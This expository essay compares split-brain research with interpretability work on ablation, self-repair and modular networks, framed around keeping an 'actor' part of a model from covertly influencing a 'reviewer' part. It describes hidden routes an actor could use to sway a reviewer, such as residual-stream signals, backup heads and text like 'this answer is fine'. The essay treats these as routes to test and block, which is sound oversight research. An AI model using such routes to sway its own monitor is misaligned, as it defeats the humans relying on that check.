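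A surviving connection can also be easy to miss. One woman studied by Funnell's group looked fully split on tests of perception, but a scan five years after surgery revealed spared fibres at both ends of her callosum. The researchers then showed her "break" on one side and "fast" on the other, and she drew breakfast. She combined the words on every such trial, although she could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides had the same colour, size or shape. The spared fibres apparently carried meaning but little visual detail, so a test that compared only shapes would have wrongly suggested that the hemispheres were separate.

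### Developing without a callosum

People whose corpus callosum never developed, a condition called callosal agenesis, often show no disconnection syndrome. In *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum*, eight such adults with normal intelligence had connectivity between the hemispheres as strong as that of eight matched controls. Other scans have revealed unusual tracts that cross through the midbrain and the underside of the forebrain and connect the two parietal lobes, which help process touch. These tracts would explain how touch information crosses without a callosum.

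The effects of a missing callosum therefore depend on whether the brain developed without it or lost it later. Similarly, *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) notes that switching off a component of a network after training is not equivalent to training the network without it. If developers left out a connection from the start, the network could learn to send the same information another way, so they need to test separately whether information leaks across a boundary set in training.

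### Routes through a transformer

Suppose part A of a transformer helps choose an answer and part B judges it. If B sits in a later layer, the shortest route from A to B is the residual stream. A adds its output to the running vector and B reads the sum. Layers in between can also read A's output, compute something from it and add the result, so A has many indirect routes to B.

Attention carries influence only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A may do its work on the tenth token, for example, and B on the fiftieth. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that within one run of the network, any influence between positions must pass through at least one attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. An experimenter can use this by blocking the heads from reading chosen tokens.

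Generated text lets later layers pass information back to earlier ones. Each token the network picks becomes part of the input, so even the first layer can read it on the next step. Cutting every internal link from A to B would therefore achieve little if A could write "this answer is fine" and B could read it. One of Funnell's patients with a complete cut used a similar external route. He saw a different word on each side and drew pictures that combined the two, but he did so far more often when he could see the paper. Funnell and colleagues suggest that the ideas were combined on the page, because both hemispheres could control the drawing hand.

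It is easy to calculate how much one residual vector could hold. If it consists of 4,096 numbers and the computer stores each in 16 bits, the limit is

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. One vector can therefore hold as much information as roughly 3,900 tokens, or several pages of text.

The figure of 65,536 bits is an upper bound because it assumes that every possible setting of every number has a different effect on the parts that read the vector. In practice, many slightly different vectors lead to the same output, and B may respond to only a few directions. The calculation also doesn't show which bits A sets or which ones B uses. Removing most of the capacity doesn't guarantee separation, because a tenth of the vector could still hold about 6,550 bits, far more than the single bit A would need to determine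 a verdict. Similarly, BT lost about nine tenths of his callosum, but the bedside tests detected no resulting deficit.

### Removing a part and cutting a link

Ablating A deprives the whole network of A's output. If B then judges badly, it may be because B needed A's information or because the answer it was judging no longer made sense. Callosotomy avoids this ambiguity because both hemispheres keep working, each with its own inputs and outputs. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* contrasts callosotomy with hemispherotomy, which cuts nearly all of one hemisphere's connections, including those to the body.

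An experimenter can make a similarly limited cut in a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum. Write A's contribution as C_A and everything else that B reads as R. Normally B receives R + C_A. To cut the direct link, the experimenter gives B

R + C_A′

where C_A′ is what A produced on an unrelated text. Every other part still receives the real C_A. A keeps working, B keeps working, and only B's direct view of A has changed. However, R may contain the work of intermediate layers that have read A, and the experimenter has to deal with those routes separately.

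McGrath and colleagues use this logic to distinguish two effects of a layer. The total effect is the change in the network's answer when the experimenter changes the layer's output and lets the consequences spread. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the experimenter changes that output but holds all the other layers at their original values, so that the change can reach the answer only along the direct path. This amounts to cutting one link, from the layer to the final output. Because the layers' contributions add up once the final rescaling is held fixed, McGrath and colleagues can calculate the direct effect without rerunning the network.

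Rushing and Nanda (2024) made such a cut in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ablated an attention head and froze the output of every later component, so that none could respond to the ablation. They compared this with a run in which only the final rescaling could respond.

These experiments come closer to callosotomy than plain ablation does, but they trace the influence of one layer or head on the next word. A network equivalent of callosotomy would block every path between two larger parts and then test each part on its own tasks. A model with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP components, and each can pass information directly to every later one, so there are 2,016 direct links (64 × 63 / 2) at a single token position.

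### How a network makes up for a missing part

McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer, the score the network gives it before converting scores into probabilities. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it, although ablation should lower it by at least that much because later layers also lose the ablated layer's output.

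The later layers were compensating. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They called this increase in later attention layers the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so its training had not prepared it for missing parts.

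Rushing and Nanda found compensation in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

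Some of this "repair" comes from rescaling rather than from one part taking over another's work. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions count for more. If the correct word's logit is 15 and rescaling increases it by 2%, it rises by 0.3, as much as the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. The division is also a route by which one part can affect another, and a list of attention heads and MLPs would leave it out.

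Findings from 2026 conflict on what the rest consists of. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes backup heads that do little until the main heads are gone. To find them, the researchers removed the main heads and looked for other heads whose ablation now did more damage than before. They used a well-studied task in which the small model GPT-2 has to work out which person in a sentence receives something. The method ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers removed the main heads and froze the backups so that they could not respond, performance dropped sharply. Freezing the backups is close to cutting a single link, although the main heads were also gone. In all eight other models tested, adding the backups gave a more complete account of the task than random additions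 did.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead argues that much apparent self-repair is already present in the undamaged network, where some heads counteract others. Removing a head also removes the signal that triggers the head opposing it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures this in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. Certain heads lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.41, and ablating the ten most important heads for retrieving information removed 0.32 of that reduction.

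Both accounts could be right about different heads, but they have different consequences for separating two parts. A backup head that computes the same thing would give the missing information a way around a cut, whereas a counterweight that relaxes need not carry any of that information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the missing block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance, which supports the view that compensation is more than a general reaction to damage.

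The problem may grow with model size. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) traces the Hydra effect to layered structure in the training data, which favours spreading prediction across several components. It argues that larger models and more complex reasoning both reinforce this redundancy.

A network compensates within one forward pass, the single run that turns an input into a prediction. Its parameters stay the same, so it has learned nothing from the damage. The closest parallel in patients is the relay that Roland and colleagues saw one day after surgery. If BT's brain reorganised over months or years, that was more like retraining a network after removing a part, a step that *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* deliberately omits. Results for a patient may therefore go out of date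 as the brain changes, while results for a network remain valid until somebody trains it further.

### Checking that no other route remains

The third condition is that no other route carries the same influence. To test it, an experimenter first has to specify which influence to block, such as a signal from the actor that makes the reviewer approve regardless of the evidence. The cut then has to cover the residual stream, attention to the actor's tokens and any text the actor writes for the reviewer, while leaving a record of the action available.

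Correlation between the two parts would be a poor test of the cut. Their activity could rise and fall together simply because both read the same prompt, as the hemispheres of Santander's patients did during a film. A better test would be to keep the prompt and the record of the action fixed, change the actor's internal state and see whether the verdict changes. The experimenter should repeat this with different kinds of information, since the woman who drew breakfast passed some tests of separation and failed others. Repeating it with likely backup heads frozen would show whether they had been masking the effect of the cut.

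The number of trials matters too. If the actor's hidden influence changes one verdict in a hundred, 100 trials have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 trials have a 5% chance. Bekir's patients grew tired after a few dozen trials, but researchers can run a network through thousands and record every internal value.

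## How hemispheres specialise, and artificial networks built in two halves

Cutting the connection between two parts does not give them different jobs. Bekir's patients already depended on the left hemisphere for speech before their operations, and surgery only exposed this difference. An actor and a reviewer would also need different jobs before anyone separated them. This section is about how a brain comes to divide its work and whether engineers have managed to copy the arrangement.

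### How to tell which side is dominant

Neurologists call a hemisphere dominant for a function if the function depends more on it than on the other hemisphere. The Wada test is the most direct way to find out which hemisphere is dominant for speech. A doctor injects a short-acting anaesthetic into the artery that feeds one hemisphere, and that hemisphere largely stops working for a few minutes. During that time, the doctor asks the patient to count aloud or name objects. If the patient's speech fails, it depends on that hemisphere. The doctor then tests the other hemisphere. The test is in effect a temporary ablation of half the brain, and doctors mostly reserve it for people who are about to have brain surgery.

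Functional MRI is safer. A volunteer does a language task in a scanner, and researchers compare the activity on the two sides with a laterality index:

LI = (L − R) / (L + R)

L and R are the amounts of activity on the left and right. If 300 points in the left hemisphere respond to the task and 100 in the right, the index is 200/400, or 0.5. It runs from −1 (all right) to +1 (all left), so dominance is a matter of degree, but researchers often use cut-offs to classify people as "left", "right" or "bilateral". A scan can't show whether the person would fail the task without the more active side, so the Wada test is used to check this.

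Behavioural tests of specialisation can be done outside a hospital. In dichotic listening, a person hears two different syllables at once, one in each ear, and reports what they heard. Most people do better with the right ear, whose stronger pathway leads to the left hemisphere. Visual half-field tests flash words to one side of the point of gaze, as Gazzaniga did with his patients. To test movement, researchers compare the speed and precision of the two hands.

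These tests can give conflicting results. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023), in *Lateralization in Agents' Decision Making*, report that people with more strongly left-sided language do better on verbal tasks when researchers measure dominance by dichotic listening, but that people with more symmetric language do better when researchers use the visual half-field. So it is unclear whether strong dominance is an advantage.

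Handedness is a poor guide to which hemisphere is dominant for language. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) reports that the left hemisphere is dominant in about 95% of right-handers and 70% of left-handers. If 90% of people are right-handed, right-handers without left dominance make up 4.5% of the population (5% of 90%), and left-handers without it make up 3% (30% of 10%). Most people without left dominance are therefore right-handed. Han and colleagues also cite research that found no apparent loss of language ability in people with right-sided language.

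### The logical left and the creative right

Arithmetic does not fit neatly into the popular division between a logical left hemisphere and a creative right one. Sperry's group found that the disconnected left hemisphere was better at arithmetic, but the right could also do some calculation, as Zaidel and Fabri (2024) point out in *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*. They also describe a later review of neurological patients, healthy adults and children, which found a larger contribution from the right hemisphere and suggested that both sides normally take part in calculation.

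Creativity doesn't fit the scheme well either. Writing a poem is creative, and it takes language, which in most people depends mainly on the left hemisphere.

The differences researchers do find are narrower. In one classic experiment, people looked at a large letter made up of small ones. They detected the small letters faster when the picture went to the left hemisphere and the large letter faster when it went to the right. For movement, *Left/Right brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics* (Rinaldo, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) summarises evidence that the dominant hand moves more efficiently while the other is better at keeping still. In a task that resembled slicing bread, the dominant hand cut straighter and the other hand held the loaf more steadily.

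### Growing up with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove a whole hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or disconnect it from the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy) to stop severe seizures. Children who have this surgery lose far less than half of their abilities, the permanent loss we would expect if each hemisphere could do only its usual work. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a report on a person born with only one developed hemisphere, cites a series of 71 children who had a hemispherectomy at an average age of 7.2 years and whose cognitive performance changed little. However, each child was compared with their own performance before surgery, which seizures may already have lowered, so the stable scores were not necessarily normal.

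Children who lose the language-dominant hemisphere are the best test of whether the other one can take over language. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who had their dominant left hemisphere surgically disconnected in Paris between the ages of 4 and 8. Their verbal comprehension reached the normal range after three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. The right hemisphere had learned to understand language but did not match everything a left hemisphere usually does.

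Larger groups show the same limit. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* reviews treatments for the disease those six children had, an inflammation that typically destroys one hemisphere. In one series of 40 patients, cognition improved after surgery, but language and verbal IQ were better in those who had lost the non-dominant hemisphere.

The effect of losing tissue on one side of the brain also depends on how widely the function was spread. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* reports on patients who lost part of the visual system on one side in childhood. As a group, they had trouble recognising faces and objects, but not words. The proposed explanation is that word recognition normally needs only one hemisphere, usually the left, while face and object recognition use both. Patients who had lost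 this tissue on the left did worse overall than a comparison group of other left-sided patients, perhaps because the right hemisphere had to support reading as well as its usual functions. Right-sided patients showed no such difference.

Age probably matters, but it doesn't set an absolute limit. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after a massive stroke and surgery left him with one working hemisphere. He is a single case, and the researchers chose him because he had done well.

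A hemisphere's usual role therefore depends partly on how it developed, since much the same tissue can learn a different role if the other hemisphere is missing early enough in life.

### Why divide the work at all?

If either hemisphere can learn so much, it is not obvious why they specialise. One explanation, cited in *The relationship between interhemispheric homotopic functional connectivity and left-right difference*, is that in a large brain, distance confines fast processing to one hemisphere. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a signal takes about 13 milliseconds to cross between the two motor areas. A computation that crossed ten times would be delayed by 130 milliseconds, which is long enough to matter for speech. Delay does not explain why language is usually handled by the left hemisphere. Some anatomical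 differences between the hemispheres are present at birth, which suggests a genetic bias that practice may then strengthen.

Specialisation might also avoid duplicated work. If only one hemisphere handles grammar, the other has room for something else. The best behavioural evidence comes from chicks. Siddique and colleagues cite experiments in which lateralised chicks searching for food were better at noticing a model predator than non-lateralised ones. Presumably one side of the brain can watch for danger while the other looks for grain.

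But a duplicate circuit can also serve as a backup. *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theory by Luís Seoane in which the outcome depends on the balance between energy use, circuit reliability and task complexity. On this view, unreliability favours keeping two copies of a circuit, while high energy use favours keeping one.

*Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) estimated the energy needed to drive different patterns of brain activity, using data from 100 people. In all seven networks examined, patterns balanced across both hemispheres needed less energy than one-sided patterns. One-sided activity therefore doesn't automatically save energy. This doesn't refute the duplication account, because the energy needed to drive a pattern is separate from the resources needed to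 build and maintain two circuits. But saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation in general, since specialised groups of neurons also appear in language models, whose training does not penalise active neurons.

Another account of specialisation relies on inhibition. Most callosal fibres are excitatory, but many of their targets inhibit neighbouring cells, so the net effect may be to reduce activity in the opposite hemisphere. A small early advantage on one side could then grow, because the stronger side would suppress the other and get more practice.

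The evidence for this is mixed. Zaidel and Fabri report that magnetic stimulation of the right parietal lobe increased coordinated activity with the matching area on the left. They say this challenges the idea that the hemispheres inhibit each other, but they also link the increase to inhibitory effects of the stimulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. Adults still speak with the left hemisphere after a callosotomy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, so inhibition through the callosum cannot be necessary to maintain dominance. It could still help to establish dominance in childhood.

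Researchers can retrain an artificial network with a different connection between its two halves. The closest equivalent in people would be to rerun a child's development with a different corpus callosum, which is impossible. Most researchers who have built networks in two halves, however, were hoping for better performance, not testing a theory of the brain.

### One half for details, one for the whole

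In 2022, Rajagopalan and colleagues built an image-recognition network in two halves. Each of their small training pictures had a specific label, such as "seal", and a general one, such as "sea creature". They trained the left half on the 100 specific labels, to encourage attention to local detail, and the right half on the 20 general labels, to encourage attention to the whole. Then they froze both halves and trained a final layer to use the features from both. The halves exchanged no signals before that layer, so the network had no equivalent of the corpus callosum.

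With the better of the two network designs tested, the specialised pair identified 71.4% of specific labels and 80.7% of general ones, while an equally large pair without specialisation identified 68.8% and 78.8%. Specialisation therefore improved accuracy beyond any effect of size.

An ordinary ensemble did better still, with 72.2% on specific labels and 81.8% on general ones. It averaged the answers of two separately trained networks that had each learned both kinds of label. The specialised pair beat it only on general labels in the other design. The ensemble probably did better because its members were stronger individually. In the better design, the half trained only on general labels scored 75.9% on them, while a single network of the same kind trained on both scored 78.3%, apparently because learning the specific labels also teaches a network something about the general ones.

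### Two halves and two hands

Rinaldo and colleagues connected the two halves of a network with an artificial callosum and then cut it. The network controlled a simulated arm with six muscles. They trained one half with an objective that rewarded efficient movement and the other with one that favoured a stable position, and each half did better than the other at the task that suited it. The network was tiny, with two hidden layers of five neurons per half, and the callosum passed only two numbers in each direction at each layer.

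After the cut, the researchers briefly retrained only the output layer. The network recovered nearly all its ability to reach for a target, but it became much worse at holding the arm still against a push. The half that specialised in holding had evidently been using signals from the other half. Yet networks trained without a callosum from the start were better than an undivided network at holding the arm still. This resembles the difference between callosotomy, in which surgeons cut the callosum, and callosal agenesis, in which it never forms.

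In the networks with a callosum, cutting off a half's input did more damage than cutting off its output. Rinaldo and colleagues suggest that the half without input kept sending faulty signals across the callosum and disrupted the healthy half. A reviewer that reads an actor's internal states could be disrupted in the same way when the actor malfunctions.

Two halves can be useful without specialising much. In August 2026, Li and colleagues compared a two-part controller for two simulated arms with a single network with the same number of parameters. Even without communication between its parts, the two-part controller succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the single network. Both parts had the same objective, and either could move either arm. When the researchers let the parts communicate, each came to slightly favour the opposite arm. Disabling one part at a time showed no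 statistically reliable double dissociation.

In October the same team tested which conditions produce a clear division of roles. One hand had to follow a moving target while the other stayed still against pushes. The team fixed each controller's influence at 80% on the opposite hand and 20% on the hand on its own side. In some networks, tracking errors could change only the left controller and holding errors only the right. In others, both controllers learned from both kinds of error. The team also varied whether the hands kept the same jobs throughout training or swapped them.

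The controllers specialised most when they had separate objectives and each hand kept the same job. These networks succeeded in 81.3% of trials, compared with 71.1% for networks with shared objectives and fixed jobs. When the hands swapped jobs, separate objectives produced almost no specialisation of the intended kind and the lowest success rate, 28.0%. The objective conflicted with the wiring because half the time the tracking controller mainly influenced the hand that was supposed to stay still.

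The specialists were also inflexible. When Li and colleagues reversed the hands' jobs without retraining, the specialists' success rate fell from 81.3% to 0.9%. In networks with shared objectives and hands that swapped jobs, it fell only from 41.4% to 39.9%. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since the specialists had never practised the reversed jobs. Still, a developer who trains a reviewer on one fixed arrangement should expect to need to test it on others.

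These experiments give the delay account little support. As the delay between the controllers increased from zero to 200 milliseconds, specialisation in the October networks first fell and then rose back to roughly where it had started, while success improved throughout. But these delays were up to 15 times longer than the one in the human motor system, and the tasks were simple, so the result is weak evidence about why human language is lateralised.

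Designers can also explicitly train parts of a network to differ. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes training that reduces the information two groups of neurons share. When the network had to reproduce two different mathematical systems, the groups usually divided the systems between them, but in some runs the groups did not match the two systems.

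### Two memory banks and three kinds of coupling

The closest test of the inhibition account is *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory*, published by Hong Jeong in March 2026. Jeong added two memory banks, left and right, to a small transformer. Each bank has 16 slots, and each slot holds a vector that persists from one step to the next. Attention sets the share of each incoming item that goes to each bank. The shares add up to one, so increasing one bank's share reduces the other's.

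The banks then update themselves. Leaving out the details of the matrices, the rule is

new left = γ × old left + G_L × (left content + s × right content)

new right = γ × old right + G_R × (right content + s × left content)

Here γ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and G_L and G_R strengthen slots that respond to the same items. The important term is s, the sign of the coupling. Each bank adds material from the other when s = +1 (excitatory) and subtracts it when s = −1 (inhibitory). The third version, the split-brain condition, has no cross-connections.

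The network had to learn two kinds of sequence. In the letter sequences, each letter determined the next according to a random code, so the network had to memorise 26 pairs. In the digit sequences, each digit was one more than the last, with 0 after 9, so a single rule was enough. A mixed set alternated the two. Letters were supposed to go to the left bank and digits to the right.

Jeong's measure of separation has the same form as the laterality index from brain imaging:

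separation = (left contribution − right contribution) / (left contribution + right contribution)

A perfect division gives +1 on letters and −1 on digits. A second measure, misrouting, is the share of attention that goes to the wrong bank in the mixed sequences. A perfect score is 0, and a network that favours neither bank would score 0.5. Task loss measures how badly the network predicts the next symbol, so lower is better.

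| Coupling | Separation on letters | Separation on digits | Misrouting | Accuracy, mixed | Task loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 94.4% | 0.1456 |
| Excitatory | −0.82 | −0.93 | 0.46 | 95.8% | 0.1017 |
| Inhibitory | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.03 | 94.4% | 0.1454 |

With excitatory coupling, the right bank did both jobs and specialisation disappeared, yet the network predicted better, with a task loss 30% lower than under inhibition. Training for prediction alone would therefore not have favoured keeping the banks separate. Rinaldo and colleagues saw something similar in larger networks, where one half tended to dominate and the other's weights shrank to zero.

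The title overstates the role of inhibition. The banks separated just as well with no coupling, and misrouting was slightly lower. All three versions were trained with an extra reward for sending each kind of sequence to its assigned bank, based on labels that Jeong supplied. The training therefore specified how to divide the work. Inhibition did not prevent this division, but excitation was strong enough to overcome the reward.

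The experiment is also very small. The network has about 2.5 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and a vocabulary of 40 symbols. The table gives one figure per condition and does not show how much results would vary between runs. Ordinary text also has no labels assigning each word to a bank.

A follow-up the same month, *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (Jeong, 2026), went against the first result. On a harder memory task, inhibitory coupling alone never separated the banks in 30 rounds of training, even with the labels. The banks separated only after Jeong added a buffer that keeps a running average of recent context. Misrouting then fell from 0.25 to 0.03 in one round, and soon to 0.002.

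Jeong concludes that separation needs both the buffer and inhibition. But every version with a buffer also had inhibitory coupling, so the experiment can't rule out that the buffer alone was enough. Oddly, the results also list a separation of 0.25 for the comparison transformer, which has no memory banks. The versions whose banks failed to specialise have the same value.

Separation brought no benefit in the follow-up. All versions got every arithmetic item right but only about 5% of the memory items, whether or not their banks had specialised. Clean separation is evidence of where a network sends its information, but a developer still has to measure whether the network does anything useful with it.

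### Different work, but no oversight

Most of these networks easily satisfy the first condition, because their designers drew the boundary before training. None satisfies the fourth, that the parts match the actor and reviewer roles, because neither half supervises the other. The halves divide specific labels from general ones, tracking from holding, or letters from digits. Human hemispheres also divide their work by kinds of content and skill, without one supervising the other.

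Two designs come somewhat closer. Siddique and colleagues built a system to tell cats from dogs, in which one side judges the eyes, nose and mouth and the other judges the face and the whole picture. If the two sides agree, the system answers at once. If they disagree, it examines the picture again by other methods. This guards against some errors, but both sides judge the animal, and neither examines how the other reached its answer. If both make the same mistake, the system does not examine the picture again.

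*Signal Use and Emergent Cooperation* (2025) divides the work by role. Each simulated animal has one network that chooses actions and another that sends signals to the rest of the tribe, and the two share ten memory registers that the study compares to a corpus callosum. An actor and a reviewer would also need one part that acts and one that communicates. But the signalling network learns to contribute to the tribe's culture, which doesn't require it to report truthfully on what the action network has done. To make its reports truthful, developers would have to train it on examples where they already know what the action network did, and score its reports against them.

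## Finding separable groups of neurons in trained language models

Unlike a network built in two halves, an ordinary language model is not divided in advance. If parts of it do separate jobs, researchers have to find them by experiment.

Some researchers have looked for groups of neurons in a model's connections and then tried to work out what each group did. Others have chosen a task and looked for the connections the model uses to perform it.

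### Groups in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used nothing but a network's weights. They treated each neuron as a point and joined neurons in neighbouring layers by lines, each as thick as the absolute size of the weight. A standard algorithm called spectral clustering then divided the points into groups, usually 12, while trying to keep the thick lines inside the groups. The researchers scored each division by

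n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

where W(X) is the total weight of the lines that leave group X, and vol(X) is the total weight of the lines at all its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by k, the number of groups, gives roughly the share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. A low score therefore means well-separated groups.

Clustering will find groups in any uneven set of weights, so the researchers also clustered copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Large image-recognition networks were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 of their shuffled copies. But the differences could be small. When digit-recognition networks trained with dropout and stripped of 90% of their weights were divided into ten groups, about 67% of the connection weight was between groups, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version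 of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

When Filan and colleagues divided the neurons of small networks for recognising digits or clothing into two groups (k = 2), none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies. Using four or more groups gave a positive result, so these networks had some structure but showed no sign of a two-way split like that between brain hemispheres. The researchers also tried to encourage a split by training networks to add two digits shown side by side, since different neurons could process each digit. The difference in clusterability between these networks and their shuffled copies was larger than for networks trained on two matching digits, but the networks were no more clusterable in absolute terms.

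A cluster in the wiring may not have a specific function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, disabled clusters one at a time and compared the damage with the effect of disabling random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important on average than the random groups.

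### The weights behind one task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a task and then looked for the weights that performed it. They froze a trained network, gave it examples of that task only and trained a mask, which is a set of on-off switches, one for each weight. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised every weight left on. The weights still on at the end were the module for that task. Inverting the mask removed those weights and kept the rest.

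In one test, a network had to add two pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. Sums ran from 0 to 99 and then started again at 0, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, removing the first pair's weights cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left the second pair at 100%. Removing the second pair's weights cut accuracy on that pair to 2% and left the first at 99%.

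This is a very clean double dissociation, yet both modules do addition, which the network had learned twice. When Csordás and colleagues instead trained networks to add or multiply through the same inputs and outputs, the two tasks shared weights mostly in the input and output layers. They concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are.

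That conclusion fits the hemispheres fairly well, because each has its own half of the visual field and its own hand. An actor and a reviewer in one language model would read the same text and write through the same output, so they would lack the distinct inputs and outputs that made the two additions so easy to separate.

A network can use almost all of the same weights for closely related tasks with common inputs. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained masks on a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen species. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished one target from another, and about 85% of those connected the inputs that specify the target to the next layer. So a small set of weights mainly selected the target, and the rest of the network was shared.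 The network had also not learned the tasks very well, which may help explain why it processed them so similarly.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

In August 2026 Han and colleagues asked whether large language models separate the kinds of thinking that depend on different networks in the human brain. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

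Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem with a difference in detail that changes the answer. For example, the model should continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". In a social task, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model got both versions right.

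To find the neurons behind a task, they used attribution patching:

attribution of neuron i = (z_i on the original − z_i on the alternative) × gradient

Here z_i is the neuron's activation, and the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer over the alternative changes as that activation rises. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit adds 0.1 to the preference for "are" over "is". Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron scores zero if it detects plurals but has no influence on the verb, or if it influences the verb but has the same activation in both versions.

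The formula assumes that a large change in activation has proportionally the same effect as a tiny one, so it only estimates what replacing the neuron's activation would do. But it scores every neuron at once, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million in their MLPs. For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

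They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the lists are equally long, two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of each list, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Random lists would share about 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share fewer neurons than tasks in the same domain, but far more than expected by chance.

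The attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues checked them by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model worked on a different task, using the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The table shows the averages by domain, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

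| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language was the most separable domain. Ablating its neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the reasoning neurons lowered language task scores by only 0.4 points. The evidence that social reasoning is separable is weaker. Ablating its neurons damaged social tasks more than other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Social tasks were also not significantly better protected from the ablation of other domains' neurons (p = 0.146).

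Comparing domains with each other is a stricter test of separability than comparing chosen neurons with random ones. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating key neurons changed the part of speech for 22.3% of nouns and 59.2% of adjectives, while ablating random neurons changed less than 5% of either. The key neurons clearly matter, but neurons that matter for everything would also have a larger effect than random ones.

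### Could the prompts explain the groups?

When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Grouping the prompts by similarity of meaning scored 0.39 at best, so similar prompts explain some of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

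As a further control, the researchers ran the same procedure on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the reasoning domains. This was below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, but the effect was weaker than in any large model and nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks.

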